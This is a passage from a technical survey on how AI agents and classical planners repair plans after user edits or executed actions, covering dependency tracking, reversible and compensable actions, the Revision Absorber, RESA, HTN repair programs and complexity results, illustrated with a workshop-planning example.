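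Those models are long out of date, and newer ones may not share the bias. If they do, they will overestimate how many steps depend on the one the user edited. An agent that believed the invitation depended on the caterer, just because the invitation comes later in the list, might rewrite it whenever the user changed the catering.

Some systems rerun more steps than necessary as a precaution. *CausalFlow* (2026), which looks for the step that made an agent's run fail, treats each step as dependent on all the earlier ones, so changing one step means rerunning everything after it. Under this rule, editing the caterer booking in the workshop plan would require four steps of work, although the booking's downstream set contains only one.

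*EviGraph* (2026) presents a research agent that records dependencies from hypotheses through experiments and findings to claims. After a change, it regenerates every dependent item "even when its old content appears plausible". This rule makes sense for research because a finding from an abandoned experiment can still read well, as can a workshop invitation with the old venue's address. But if the user changed only the hypothesis's wording or the workshop's room, much of the regenerated material might have been fine already.

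### Recording dependencies so that repair can stay local

Two of the more fully tested systems record which steps depend on which, and use this to limit how much of the plan has to change. *Atomic Task Graph* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents a plan as a graph in which each step is one tool call with an input and an output. An arrow from one step to another means that the second uses the first one's output.

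The language model builds the graph by dividing the task into smaller and smaller parts. Each time it replaces a step with a group of more detailed ones, the group has to take the same inputs and return a compatible output, so that the remaining steps can stay as they are. If "Book a venue" takes a date and returns a venue, the agent could replace it with "reserve the company's room" without changing the caterer booking. "Ask three venues for quotes" would break the rule because it returns quotes instead of a venue.

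Before acting, the agent simulates the plan and looks for missing steps, wrong tools and outputs that don't match the inputs they are meant to supply. If it finds a problem, or if a step fails later, it traces the faulty steps back to the smallest part of the original task that produced them all. It then repairs the section of the plan containing the faulty steps, the earlier context they need and the later steps their output affects, and leaves the rest unchanged.

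Zhang and colleagues tested the system with three small open models (7 to 8 billion parameters) on household tasks, online shopping and science exercises in simulated text environments. With Mistral-7B, the average score was 56.1, compared with 25.5 for the best competing method, and the other two models gained even more. Local repair explains only part of this improvement. On the household tasks, the system led its closest competitor by 32 points. Removing local repair lowered the score by 7.7 points, and removing the simulation lowered it by 4.9. Together, these losses are less than half of the lead, so much of the benefit probably came from how the system divides tasks and carries them out. Larger models may gain less from the extra structure.

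The simulation is best suited to user edits because it can find a broken step before the agent acts on it. With Mistral-7B, it flagged between 19% and 27% of plans as risky. In most settings, at least 74% of the warnings were correct, so up to about one in four was a false alarm. That might be acceptable when the agent is checking its own plan, but it could irritate a user who had just made a sensible edit. The arrows can also miss conflicts, because they only record which outputs a step uses. "Close the reply form" passes no output to the hotel booking, so only the simulation could catch that conflict.

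*SDA-PLANNER* (Shen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also records conditions, using a graph that connects a simulated household robot's actions to facts about the robot and the objects around it. An arrow from an action to a fact gives the value the action sets, and an arrow from a fact to an action gives the value the action needs. For example, picking something up requires an empty hand and leaves the hand full. The graph can therefore show when one step undoes a condition that another step needs.

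In one of their examples, a robot tries to pick up a tomato at step 7 and fails because its hand isn't empty. The planner searches back for the last time the hand went from empty to full, which was when the robot picked up a pan at step 3. It then rebuilds steps 2 through 8, starting where the robot looked for the pan and ending with a step that involves the same objects. To do this, it searches for a new order of actions in which each action's conditions hold when its turn comes. It leaves the rest of the plan unchanged.

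On ALFRED, a benchmark of household tasks, the planner completed 41.3% of tasks, compared with 39.3% when writing a whole new plan after each error and 35.7% when replanning only from the point of failure. The lead over whole-plan replanning is small, and all the results come from a single random seed. However, Shen and colleagues reset the environment by hand whenever whole-plan replanning started over. They call this unrealistic, so the comparison may understate the benefit of local repair.

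In their ablations, success fell when they put the violated preconditions in the prompt and let the language model rewrite the faulty section directly, without a search that enforced those preconditions. Skipping failed actions without changing the plan also lowered success, especially with the weaker of the two language models they tried.

Neither study involved a user editing a plan. Both systems respond to an error, whereas an edit can break a step that the agent won't reach for hours. In that respect an edit is easier to handle, because the agent can start looking from the edited step and has time to do so. Specifying the conditions for each action correctly is harder. SDA-Planner can ask a language model for the conditions and effects of each type of action, and a household robot has few enough types for a person to check them all. But an office agent can take on almost any task. To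 warn the user about booking the conference suite, it would need a condition covering the possibility that the hotel might bar outside caterers.

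## Edits that affect steps already carried out

So far the user has edited only pending steps. Suppose instead that the agent follows the original workshop plan through sending the invitations (step 7), and the user then changes the date in step 2 from 12 May to 19 May. The agent has already carried out four of the five later steps that depend on the date: the two bookings, the draft and the invitation. Editing step 2 does not change the effects of those four steps, just as deleting step 7 would not recall the invitations.

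### What the agent can undo

Classical planning calls an action reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state that existed before it, as *POLAR* (2026) recounts. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai and colleagues extend this to four classes of action:

| Class | What the agent can do afterwards | Workshop steps |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent (*I*) | Nothing to undo, since the action changed nothing outside the agent | 1. Collect dates; 3. Shortlist venues |
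| Reversible (*R*) | Undo the action exactly | 2. Choose a date; 6. Draft the invitation |
| Compensable (*K*) | Reach an acceptable result, at some cost | 4. Book a venue; 5. Book a caterer; 7. Send the invitation |
| Irreversible (*X*) | Nothing, or nothing at a bearable cost | None, though a settled payment would count |

Zhai and colleagues use "idempotent" only for actions that don't change the outside world, such as reading a page. The name is misleading because an idempotent action is normally one that has the same effect whether it runs once or twice, which includes deleting a file.

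The invitation is hard to classify. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable because a correction can follow it, but Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use a five-level scale and rate any message deliberately sent to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. The right classification depends on the edit. If the guests only need the correct date, a correction is enough, but if the user wants to remove a confidential name, no later message can undo the disclosure. A step's classification can also change over time, for example when the venue's free cancellation period ends.

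Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. Restoring a saved copy can erase edits someone else has made to the file since, as it did in all eight of their test cases. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's change when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they were on the same line. If a colleague has been improving the draft invitation, the workshop agent should therefore change the date in the current version.

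Compensation also can't always undo a step's effects. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) describe two such cases in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*: a cancelled trip that still costs the price of a non-refundable flight, and a supplier who acts on an offer before the sender withdraws it. Similarly, a guest may have bought a train ticket for 12 May before the correction arrives. They also warn against compensating for an action that may never have happened, such as refunding a payment that didn't go through. If the connection dropped while the invitations were going out, the agent should find out who received one before it sends corrections.

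Agents can rarely look up how to compensate for an action. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. The standard lets providers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but it has no annotation for how to reverse or compensate for the tool's effects.

### How the Revision Absorber works

Zhai and colleagues want users to be able to revise a task without stopping the agent. In their design, the agent streams its actions to the user, and the software checks for new instructions after each event. The software keeps the agent's context separate from the state of the outside world. It can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but it may not be able to restore the outside world.

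When a revision arrives, an algorithm called the Revision Absorber goes through the executed steps in order and uses a language model to check whether each compensable or irreversible step is compatible with the revised task. It stops at the first conflict, which in the workshop plan is the venue booking for 12 May (step 4). It then reverses or compensates for each of steps 4 to 7, and would call a fallback procedure if it reached an irreversible one. Finally, it cuts the agent's context back to the end of step 3 and makes a new plan from there for 19 May.

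The first formal result concerns executed actions that conflict with a revision. An idempotent action needs no repair, and a reversible one only needs its inverse to be carried out. A compensable action adds overhead that no algorithm can avoid, and an irreversible one makes it impossible to satisfy the revised task in full. The result follows directly from the definitions of these classes, so it is mainly a reminder that better planning cannot undo an irreversible action, such as sending an email.

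The second result identifies where to cut the plan to minimize the overhead of adapting it, which is the overhead of compensation plus the work discarded. Zhai and colleagues assume that cutting earlier never reduces either part, and that whether the kept steps fit the revised task depends only on the compensable and irreversible ones among them. If step *i* is the first compensable or irreversible step that conflicts with the revised task, the cut has to come before it, and cutting right after step *i* − 1 minimizes the overhead.

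This proves only that the algorithm chooses the optimal place to cut. Suppose the agent had ordered undated name badges after booking the venue. The algorithm would cancel the badges too, because it compensates for every compensable step after the cut. An agent with a record of dependencies could see that the badges don't depend on the date and keep them. The algorithm can also undo too little. If the agent had entered 12 May in a shared calendar during step 2, which comes before the cut, the entry would stay there unless the new plan happened to correct it.

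### What the experiments found

Zhai and colleagues tested the algorithm on three simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps: planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report. In each run, the user's revision arrived immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted it. A separate language model scored the outcome from 1 to 5, checking details such as the text of emails and the bookings made. These are the main results with DeepSeek-V3 as the agent, from 144 runs per method:

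| Response to the revision | Quality | Executed steps discarded | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knew of it from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77.1 |
| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136.8 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116.6 |
| Add it to the instructions and carry on | 2.78 | 0 | 137.0 |
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 | 110.0 |

The Absorber matched a full restart on quality, within the margin of error, while discarding about a fifteenth as many steps. It used 17% more tokens than the restart, so it didn't save computation. In the event-planning task, which resembles the workshop, the Absorber scored 2.71 and the restart 2.73, while adding the revision and carrying on scored 2.18.

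The evidence that rollback improves quality is weaker. The Absorber outscored carrying on by the most when revisions tightened a requirement, such as a budget limit (2.72 against 1.92). The two methods did equally well when revisions only added something. Zhai and colleagues also varied the share of tools that were idempotent or reversible, and carrying on did as well as the Absorber or slightly better at three of the four levels. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent, the Absorber scored 2.07, no better than ignoring the revision (2.08).

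The low figure for discarded steps is also partly due to the set-up, because a revision that arrives straight after the action it contradicts leaves only one step to roll back. The workshop's date change comes much later. In further runs with a scripted stand-in for the language model, when revisions arrived after all the compensable and irreversible actions, the Absorber discarded 2.10 steps on average and the restart discarded 7.67.

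A test on websites separately supports keeping work already done. In *DynaRev*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed web agents' goals partway through a task, as the earlier benchmark InterruptBench had done. When the agent kept its browser as it was and received the accumulated instructions rewritten as a single request, it met 71.8% of the requirements on average. It met 64.7% when it kept the browser and continued with the original series of messages. When the browser was reset, it met 58.6% with the original messages and 52.5% with the rewritten instructions.

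### Stopping output from the abandoned plan

When the user changes the date, the agent may still be generating text for the old plan. The usual response is to cancel the request to the language model and send a new one. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports two problems with doing this on vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Text from the old plan can still arrive after the cancellation because it is already queued. In 18 trials, 170 tokens got through. The server may also have to reprocess the whole context, although most of it hasn't changed.

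Their system, RETIRE, labels all work with a version number and handles a revision in five stages:

1. It gives the revised plan a new version number and from then on rejects output from the old version.
2. It stops the old version's computation at the next safe point, so that it can no longer write to memory.
3. It finds the longest opening stretch of text that the old and new contexts share, and checks that the stored results for that stretch are complete and valid.
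4. It starts the new version from those results.
5. It frees the old version's remaining memory later, while the new version is already running.

No obsolete tokens got through in the tests. When contexts were 90% the same, the median wait for the new version's first token fell from 1,127 to 951 milliseconds. The typical saving was 17.1%, compared with 5.6% from only stopping old work sooner and 10.3% from only reusing results. Reuse adds little if the server's ordinary cache still holds the shared text. After other requests had pushed that text out, RETIRE restarted up to 6.87 times faster than the ordinary method.

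RETIRE helped more when revisions came in quick succession. Zhang and colleagues replayed the timing of 24 interruptions from two busy minutes of a coding agent's log, using artificial prompts. With ordinary cancellation, 40,499 obsolete tokens reached the application and only three of nine final versions produced any output. With RETIRE, no obsolete tokens reached the application and all nine final versions produced output.

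"Valid" has a narrower meaning here than in a plan, because the server can reuse results only up to the first difference between the two contexts. If the workshop's date appears near the top of the prompt, changing it forces the server to reprocess the venue shortlist below, even if the shortlist is still useful. The server would have less to reprocess if the agent put the editable plan after the material it has gathered. RETIRE also leaves external actions to the agent's own software. It could block a queued instruction to send the invitations, but not an email that had already been sent.

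### Compensating steps for the new date

Treating executed steps as a fixed record, as *Plover* does, keeps the agent from losing track of what it has done. The Revision Absorber cuts steps 4 to 7 out of the agent's context, which is risky. If the planner's description of the world doesn't mention the first invitation, the agent may send a second one that reads like an invitation to a different event. *AgentRewind* (2026) also returns an agent to an earlier point, but it restores the context and the environment together and keeps a memory of the earlier attempt. That can work in a sandbox, but the agent can't restore the guests' inboxes to how they were before the first invitation.

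A fixed record can still accommodate a user who wants to change a completed step, as four participants in the Magentic-UI study did. The agent can take the edit as a request and turn it into new pending steps. For the changed date, it would add five before step 8:

| Added step | Executed steps it responds to | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| A. Check that guests, venue and caterer can manage 19 May, and what the change would cost | 1, 4, 5 | – |
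| B. Move the venue booking | 4 | Any fee |
| C. Move the caterer booking | 5 | Any fee |
| D. Draft a correction that gives both dates | 6 | – |
| E. Send the correction and ask for new replies | 7 | The first invitation, and any travel that guests have booked |

Step A comes first because an agent that cancelled the venue before checking 19 May could end up with no venue on either date. If the agent finds a fee in step A, it should ask the user before going on to step B. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that logs every tool call, pairs it with a call that compensates for it, such as cancelling a flight, and runs the compensating calls in reverse order when a task fails. That suits a trip the user has given up on, but here the user still wants the workshop.

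RAC also assumes that a tool with no known compensation has no side effects, which Perera and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. It would therefore treat an email tool with no "unsend" function as harmless, and nobody would tell the guests about the new date.

Step 8, "Book hotel rooms from the replies", stays in the plan with the same wording, but it now needs the replies to step E. The agent already has replies to the first invitation, so a check for "replies" alone will pass and let the agent book rooms for the wrong night. The condition has to be "replies for the chosen date".

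An agent can avoid some compensation by delaying the steps that are hardest to undo. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes reservations immediately, because it can cancel them, but holds a confirmation email until the whole booking is settled. In a test, the system sent all 500 emails that should have gone out and none of the 500 that should not have. The workshop agent can't hold its invitations for long, because it needs the replies to book hotel rooms. But it could ask the user to confirm the date just before sending them, while a change would still affect only the two bookings and a draft.

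## How classical planners repair a plan

When an edit leaves pending steps without something they need, the agent has to find another way to reach the goal from its current state. Classical planners can search for one automatically because every action in their library has stated preconditions and effects. A planner working from scratch adds actions to an empty plan, but one repairing a plan starts with the old plan, so it must also be able to remove actions. In *A Domain-Independent Algorithm for Plan Adaptation*, the program can make any choice an ordinary planner could at each point in the search, and it can also retract an earlier decision.

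### Removing steps and extending what remains

Van der Krogt and de Weerdt give the most general account of repair in *Plan Repair as an Extension of Planning*. They treat an unfinished plan as a set of constraints, such as "the plan contains this action", that represents every sequence of actions satisfying all of them. Planning adds constraints until one of those sequences solves the problem. Repair can also remove constraints, a step they call unrefinement.

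Their example is a driver who finds a flat tyre before a meeting. Adding steps to change the tyre would make the old plan work again. If that would take too long, the driver has to remove "drive to the meeting" and add steps for taking a taxi, which a planner that could only add steps could not do.

The procedure takes the current plan, the problem to solve and a history of the changes tried so far:

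1. If no sequence of actions satisfies the plan's constraints, report failure.
2. If the plan solves the problem, return it.
3. Otherwise, remove constraints or add new ones, which produces a set of candidate plans.
4. Record the change in the history, to avoid repeating work or going round in circles.
5. Pick a candidate and start again from step 1.

This template doesn't specify which actions to remove. Trying every combination would take too long, because the number grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt therefore remove actions from the edges inwards. One edge is the actions that rely on the current situation, and the other is the actions that produce a goal or an effect that no other step uses. In each round, the program extends every group of removable actions by one causal link and merges any groups that overlap.

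Suppose that something goes wrong in the original workshop plan after step 3. Step 4 relies on the current situation, since the date and the shortlist already exist, while steps 5 and 8 produce catering and hotel rooms. The program would consider these removals:

| Round | Groups of steps it can remove |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4, or 5, or 8 |
| 2 | 4, 5 and 6 together, or 7 and 8 together |
| 3 | All five pending steps |

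For each group, the program estimates how much work it would take to complete the plan without those steps. It passes the most promising remainder to an ordinary planner, which from then on can only add steps. If that fails, the program tries the other groups and then moves to the next round. In the last round, it discards the whole plan and replans. The workshop plan has only three rounds, because the program moves quickly from small repairs to a new plan when the plan is short. The program also cannot remove a step from the middle of the plan without removing others. For example, if it removes the sending of the invitation (step 7), it must also remove the hotel booking, although the planner may put the booking back.

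Some planners can estimate the remaining work only for a plan that has no gaps from its first step onward. When a plan does have gaps, the program turns each surviving fragment into a single artificial action with the fragment's combined preconditions and effects. For example, drafting the invitation, sending it and booking the rooms could become one action that needs a venue and provides rooms. The planner then estimates the work needed to build a plan from scratch, with these fragments available as ready-made parts.

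Van der Krogt and de Weerdt added their method to an existing planner, VHPOP, which increased its code from 21,080 lines to 23,757. They tested it on more than 250 problems about robots carrying balls, parcel deliveries and rockets, each with a small change to the starting situation or the goals. Repair was faster than replanning from scratch in all but a few cases. The method also beat GPG, an earlier repair program, on four of the five groups of problems, but lost on the rockets. The estimate was sometimes misleading. In one delivery problem, the planner backtracked 228 times when repairing the plan, compared with 45 times when replanning from scratch.

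The method tends to keep much of the old plan because it removes small groups first. However, it has no target for stability and returns the first solution it finds, so a solution closer to the old plan may exist.

### Searching outwards from the old plan

Fox and colleagues based their repair method on LPG, a planner that works by modifying plans. *Planning Through Stochastic Local Search and Temporal Action Graphs in LPG* (2011) describes the search. LPG starts with a candidate plan that may have flaws, such as a step with an unmet precondition. It lists the small changes it could make, gives each an estimated score, applies the best one and repeats until no flaws remain or it reaches a limit on the number of changes. LPG starts from an empty plan by default, but it can also start from an existing one.

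The repair version, LPG-adapt, always starts from an existing plan. *Case-Based Merging Techniques in OAKPLAN* (2013) presents a system that stores old plans and uses LPG-adapt to adapt them to new problems. The paper lists three occasions for adapting a plan: an action fails, new information rules out some of the planned actions, or someone adds or removes a goal. After the user deletes the venue booking, the flaws would be the missing venue in steps 5 and 6. LPG-adapt might add a step that provides a venue, or drop a step that needs one and look for another way to meet the goal.

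When Fox and colleagues compared their method with replanning from scratch, it kept more of the old plan and produced new plans more efficiently. Later researchers cite this result as evidence for the benefits of repair. The result is empirical and guarantees nothing about any particular plan, because a local search can stop at a flawless plan that is not the closest to the old one. The search also makes random choices, so the same edit may lead to different repairs on different runs. If LPG-adapt reaches its limit without finding a solution, the user cannot tell whether one exists.

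### Turning repair into a cost problem

*Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation*, by Alessandro Saetti and Enrico Scala, provides the missing guarantee. Their method, RESA, rewrites the problem so that the lowest-cost plan is also the one closest to the old plan, and leaves the search to any planner that can minimise cost.

RESA makes copies of the available actions and gives each copy a price. It also adds a fact *d*ᵢ for every step *i* of the old plan, meaning that the new plan has accounted for that step. The planner can then do five kinds of thing:

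| Action | When the planner can use it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse step *i* of the old plan | Its usual preconditions hold; this makes *d*ᵢ true | 0 |
| Use an action that was not in the old plan | Its usual preconditions hold | 1 |
| Repeat an old action more often than the old plan did | The planner has already reused every old occurrence | 1 |
| Declare the new plan finished | Once | 0 |
| Give up step *i* of the old plan | Only after declaring the plan finished; this makes *d*ᵢ true | 1 |

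If *G* is the original goal and the old plan has *n* steps, the new goal is

*G*′ = *G* ∧ *d*₁ ∧ *d*₂ ∧ … ∧ *d*ₙ

The planner therefore has to reach the original goal and either reuse or drop each old step. A reused step counts as 0 and each dropped or added step counts as 1, so the total is exactly Fox and colleagues' distance.

Saetti and Scala prove that the rewritten problem has a solution whenever the original has one, and that its lowest-cost solution gives a plan at the smallest possible distance from the old one. The rewriting adds only as many facts and actions as the length of the old plan requires. But the distance ignores the order of steps and the original action costs, which RESA replaces with its own, so the closest plan may have a high original cost. *Planning with Minimal Disruption* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2026) uses similar costs to minimise changes to the state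 of the world instead of changes to a plan.

To test RESA, Saetti and Scala took problems from the 2018 International Planning Competition and carried out one, two or five random actions before the plan began, so that the plan no longer matched the starting situation. This produced 666 repair problems, each with a 30-minute limit. Finding the closest plan was often easier than finding the shortest new one. A standard optimal search solved 234 of 318 problems with RESA and 125 without it, because it could first explore the reused steps, which add nothing to the distance from the old plan. With Delfi1, the planner that won the 2018 competition, RESA solved 229 problems, slightly fewer than the 243 solved without it. Saetti and Scala suspect that Delfi1 spends too long preparing the rewritten problems, in which every action is already spelled out for particular objects.

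They also compared RESA with LPG-adapt, which could handle only three of the seven domains: a farming game (Agricola), a data network and a team of construction robots (Termes). They ran RESA once with Delfi1, which guarantees the smallest distance, and once with Lama, which finds a solution quickly and then tries to improve it.

| Domain (problems) | LPG-adapt solved | RESA with Delfi1 solved | Average distance, LPG-adapt / Delfi1 | RESA with Lama solved | Average distance, LPG-adapt / Lama |
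|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agricola (48) | 16 | 14 | 126.5 / 14.5 | 43 | 136.1 / 106.7 |
| Data network (48) | 48 | 48 | 4.94 / 1.85 | 48 | 4.94 / 2.73 |
| Termes (54) | 54 | 35 | 0.80 / 0.63 | 48 | 0.79 / 108.0 |

In Agricola, LPG-adapt's plans were almost nine times as far from the old plan as they needed to be. In Termes, they were nearly as close as possible, and LPG-adapt solved every problem. The last column shows how much the results depend on the planner. Without an optimal search, RESA's weights guide the planner but don't guarantee the closest repair. In Termes, where the old plans were very long, Lama's repairs were over a hundred times as far from the old plan as LPG-adapt's.

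An average distance below 1 also means that many of the old Termes plans still worked, or nearly worked, after the disturbance. Random actions at the start of a plan can be harmless, unlike deleting the venue booking, so these results may slightly overstate how well all the methods perform.

### Redoing part of a hierarchy

The approaches above treat a plan as a set of actions. A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner also records why each action is there. It starts with a broad task and uses a library of methods to break it into smaller ones until only actions remain. "Organise the workshop" might break down into "set the date" (steps 1 and 2), "arrange venue and food" (steps 3 to 5) and "handle the guests" (steps 6 to 8). This produces a tree of tasks, so a repair program can start with the smallest task that contains the failure.

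*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*, by Paul Zaidins, Robert Goldman and colleagues, examines three programs. Two of them work outwards from the failure:

- **SHOPFixer** keeps a graph of causal links and tasks. After a disturbance, it follows the links to find the first pending action or method whose preconditions no longer hold. It freezes the executed steps, makes a new plan for the task that contained the failure and puts the result back into the tree. If this doesn't work, it jumps back to a decision higher up.
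- **IPyHOPPER** keeps no such graph. It redoes the task that produced the failed action, starting from the current situation, and moves up the tree only when every way of doing that task has failed. It then simulates the rest of the plan. If the simulation fails at a later action, it starts another repair there.

REWRITE, the third program, is closer to RESA, since it writes a new planning problem and leaves the search to an ordinary hierarchical planner. Every solution to the new problem must begin with exactly the actions already executed, and the last of these now has the disturbance among its effects. The planner works through the whole task again from the beginning. REWRITE repairs the plan in the sense that it keeps the executed actions, but it ignores stability and places no limit on how much the pending steps can change.

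The programs also differ in what counts as a repair. Suppose a task breaks down into actions *a*, *b* and *c*, and *c* becomes impossible after the agent has carried out *a* and *b*. The library has a second method for the task, with the actions *a*′, *b*′ and *c*′. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER will restart the task with the second method, so the agent carries out *a*, *b*, *a*′, *b*′, *c*′ in all. REWRITE rejects this because no combination of methods in the library produces that whole sequence.

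In one test problem, for example, a satellite has calibrated an instrument and turned towards its target when the instrument loses its calibration. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER calibrate it again. But in this library an observation always follows a calibration, so no legitimate plan contains two calibrations in a row, and REWRITE reports that the problem has no solution.

REWRITE is not always stricter. It can reassign an executed step to a different method, including one whose conditions held at the start of the task but no longer do, and Zaidins and colleagues prove that this sometimes allows a solution that SHOPFixer lacks. They also prove that IPyHOPPER can produce every repair that SHOPFixer can, and some that it can't. SHOPFixer checks the conditions of both methods and actions, while IPyHOPPER checks only those of actions. Suppose the method for booking an outside venue applies only when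 the company has no free room. If a room became free before the agent booked anything, SHOPFixer could detect the change, but IPyHOPPER would let the booking proceed because that action would still work.

Zaidins and colleagues experimented with 20 problems about satellites, 20 about planetary rovers and 30 about a factory filling orders (Openstacks). They ran each problem 50 times with one random disturbance, such as a lost rock sample, and stopped any run after five minutes.

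| Domain | Runs per program | SHOPFixer | IPyHOPPER | REWRITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 60–85%, depending on the problem |
| Rovers | 1,000 | 97.3% | 92.5% | 90.2% |
| Openstacks | 1,500 | 100% | 97.0% | 100% |

The Rovers percentages come from the paper's full results table. The paper's discussion gives higher failure counts for all three programs (35, 97 and 99 instead of 27, 75 and 98), but the ranking is the same.

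REWRITE's perfect score on Openstacks is partly due to how the researchers prepared that domain. They added an action that returns an order to the waiting list so that disturbances wouldn't make the problems unsolvable, and this also gave REWRITE a legitimate way to redo work. A repair program's success therefore depends on whether the library's author anticipated disturbances. Most planning libraries come from competitions in which no disturbances occur.

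IPyHOPPER was usually the fastest on easy problems, although it runs in interpreted Python and SHOPFixer runs in compiled Lisp. SHOPFixer's graph helped on harder problems. On the largest rover problem, SHOPFixer repaired all 50 plans, while IPyHOPPER repaired 18 and ran out of time on the other 32. REWRITE was the slowest because it rebuilds the whole plan, including the part already executed. Zaidins and colleagues had to write their own version of REWRITE because no working version was available, and they advise taking its run times "with a large grain of salt". REWRITE's original developers had not yet tried to make it efficient.

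REWRITE is slow, but its failures can still be useful. Nearly all of them were proofs that no solution existed under its definition, whereas most of IPyHOPPER's were timeouts. After a proof, an agent can tell the user that the edited plan cannot work with the actions it has, but after a timeout it can only report that it found no solution.

The comparison measured success and speed but not how much of each old plan survived, so it doesn't show whether redoing the smallest failed task produces the plan closest to the old one. Redoing a small task near the failure could take five new steps when a change higher up would take one.

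The two definitions of repair lead to different results when an edit arrives late. Suppose the user changes the workshop's date after the invitations have gone out. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER, the permissive programs, could restart "handle the guests" from the beginning and send a newly drafted invitation as if the first had never existed, which might confuse the guests. REWRITE, which is stricter, would find no solution unless the library contained a method for sending corrections. Either way, somebody has to add that method.

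### Writing the user's edits as constraints

None of these experiments involved a person editing a plan, so the planner could use any repair. Without limits on its repairs, a planner could also restore a step that the user had deleted.

A user might delete step 4, the venue booking, after the agent has finished steps 1 to 3. If the agent then gives RESA the five original pending steps as the plan to stay close to, a plan that reuses all five has a distance of 0. RESA guarantees the smallest distance, so it restores the deleted step.

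If the agent gives RESA the edited plan instead, restoring the venue booking and asking for the address of the company's room both cost 1, so an optimal planner may return either plan. It can return the plan that asks for the address only if its library has an action for asking and its model of the world includes the room. If the user hasn't mentioned the room, booking a venue is the only repair the planner can find.

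The other methods can make the same mistake. After removing steps, van der Krogt and de Weerdt's program can add any action that helps, and booking a venue is the obvious way to supply a missing venue. LPG-adapt can also add the booking. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER would detect that the caterer booking has no venue and redo "arrange venue and food". If the library's only method for that task includes booking a venue, the repaired plan will include that step again.

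To prevent this, the agent can translate each edit into a constraint that every new plan has to satisfy. Classical planners have no special place for a user's edits, but the ordinary parts of a planning problem are enough:

| The user's edit | What the constraint requires | How to write it for a planner |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes "book a venue" | A forbidden action: the plan must not contain it | Remove the action from the library |
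| Moves "draft the invitation" ahead of "book a caterer" | An order: the draft comes first | Drafting sets a marker, and booking the caterer has that marker as a precondition |
| Rewrites "book a caterer" as "order lunch from the canteen" | A required action: the plan must contain the new step | Ordering lunch sets a marker, the marker becomes part of the goal, and the old action leaves the library |

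These markers work like the ones in Talamadupula and colleagues' warehouse experiment, except that the planner cannot ignore a marker in exchange for a penalty. Steps the user adds can also have markers.

The move needs its marker because the plan works with the steps in either order and RESA's distance measure ignores order. The planner could otherwise return the steps in their old order at a distance of 0, even though the user may have wanted to see the draft before spending money on food. The marker makes the planner put the caterer booking after the draft. The agent should also make both steps part of the goal, since a planner could otherwise satisfy the ordering by leaving one out.

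The agent also has to choose carefully which actions to forbid. Planners usually treat "book the Riverside Hall" and "book the Town Hall" as separate actions. If step 4 named the Riverside Hall and the agent removed only that action, the planner could book the Town Hall instead. Removing every action that provides a venue would go too far, because it would also rule out the company's room. Similarly, if a plan contains two identical reminders and the user deletes one, the agent has to limit reminders to one instead of banning them. RESA already counts how often a plan has used each action, and the same counters could enforce the limit.

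Once the agent has removed "book a venue" and its equivalents, the planner can no longer restore step 4. If the planner's model includes the company's room, the closest plan, at a distance of 1, is now the correct repair. If it doesn't, no plan will work, and the agent can ask the user where the workshop will take place. If the workshop has moved online, the agent also has to change the goals, because with only a constraint on step 4, the planner would still include catering and hotel rooms.

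When the user has made several edits, a proof that no plan exists does not show which edit is responsible. The agent can find out by lifting one constraint at a time and planning again. If the problem becomes solvable without the ban on booking a venue but stays unsolvable without the reordering, the ban is part of the conflict, and the agent can ask about that edit alone. Each test requires solving another planning problem, which is practical for an eight-step workshop but may not be for plans the size of those in Termes. Hierarchical planners can also fail because a required step has to belong to some method in the library. If no method includes ordering from the canteen, the planner will reject the user's rewritten step even though the agent could carry it out.

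## When repair is better than replanning

An agent that can both repair a plan and replan has to choose between them after each edit. In most experiments, repair takes less computing time, but complexity theory doesn't guarantee this, even when the user has changed only one step. The choice also depends on factors other than computing time.

### Why repair can be harder than starting again

Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, compared how fast computing time can grow with problem size when modifying an old plan and when planning from scratch. Both tasks are PSPACE-complete in general, which means that every known method takes impractically long on the hardest problems. Modifying a plan can't be easier in the worst case, because planning from scratch is the same as modifying an empty plan.

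An agent that repairs its own plan usually starts much closer to a solution. Nebel and Koehler also looked at problems in which the new goal differs from the old one by a single fact. Even then, modifying the old plan is not guaranteed to be easier than planning from scratch. A planner could build any plan from nothing by adding one goal at a time and modifying the plan after each addition, so if every such modification were easy, planning from scratch would be easy too.

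Their other main result is that, for some problems, planning from scratch takes polynomial time but conservative modification, which has to keep as much of the old plan as possible, is NP-complete. The difficulty comes from choosing which old steps to keep. In the proof, the old plan contains a pair of steps for each variable in a logical formula, and the new goal forces the planner to delete one step from every pair. Each deletion sets a variable to true or false, so choosing the right deletions means finding values that make the formula true, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

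Nebel and Koehler conclude that keeping as many steps as possible is a poor way to save computing time. They think it makes sense only when an agent is penalized for dropping steps already planned. They also argue that, contrary to Kambhampati and Hendler's claim, PRIAR doesn't modify plans minimally, because its method for choosing what to keep runs in polynomial time, while finding the largest reusable part is PSPACE-hard.

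### Why repair is often faster anyway

These results describe the hardest problems, and many repair programs avoid the extra difficulty by not searching for the plan closest to the original. For example, Van der Krogt and de Weerdt's program returns the first solution it finds, and it was faster than replanning in nearly all their tests.

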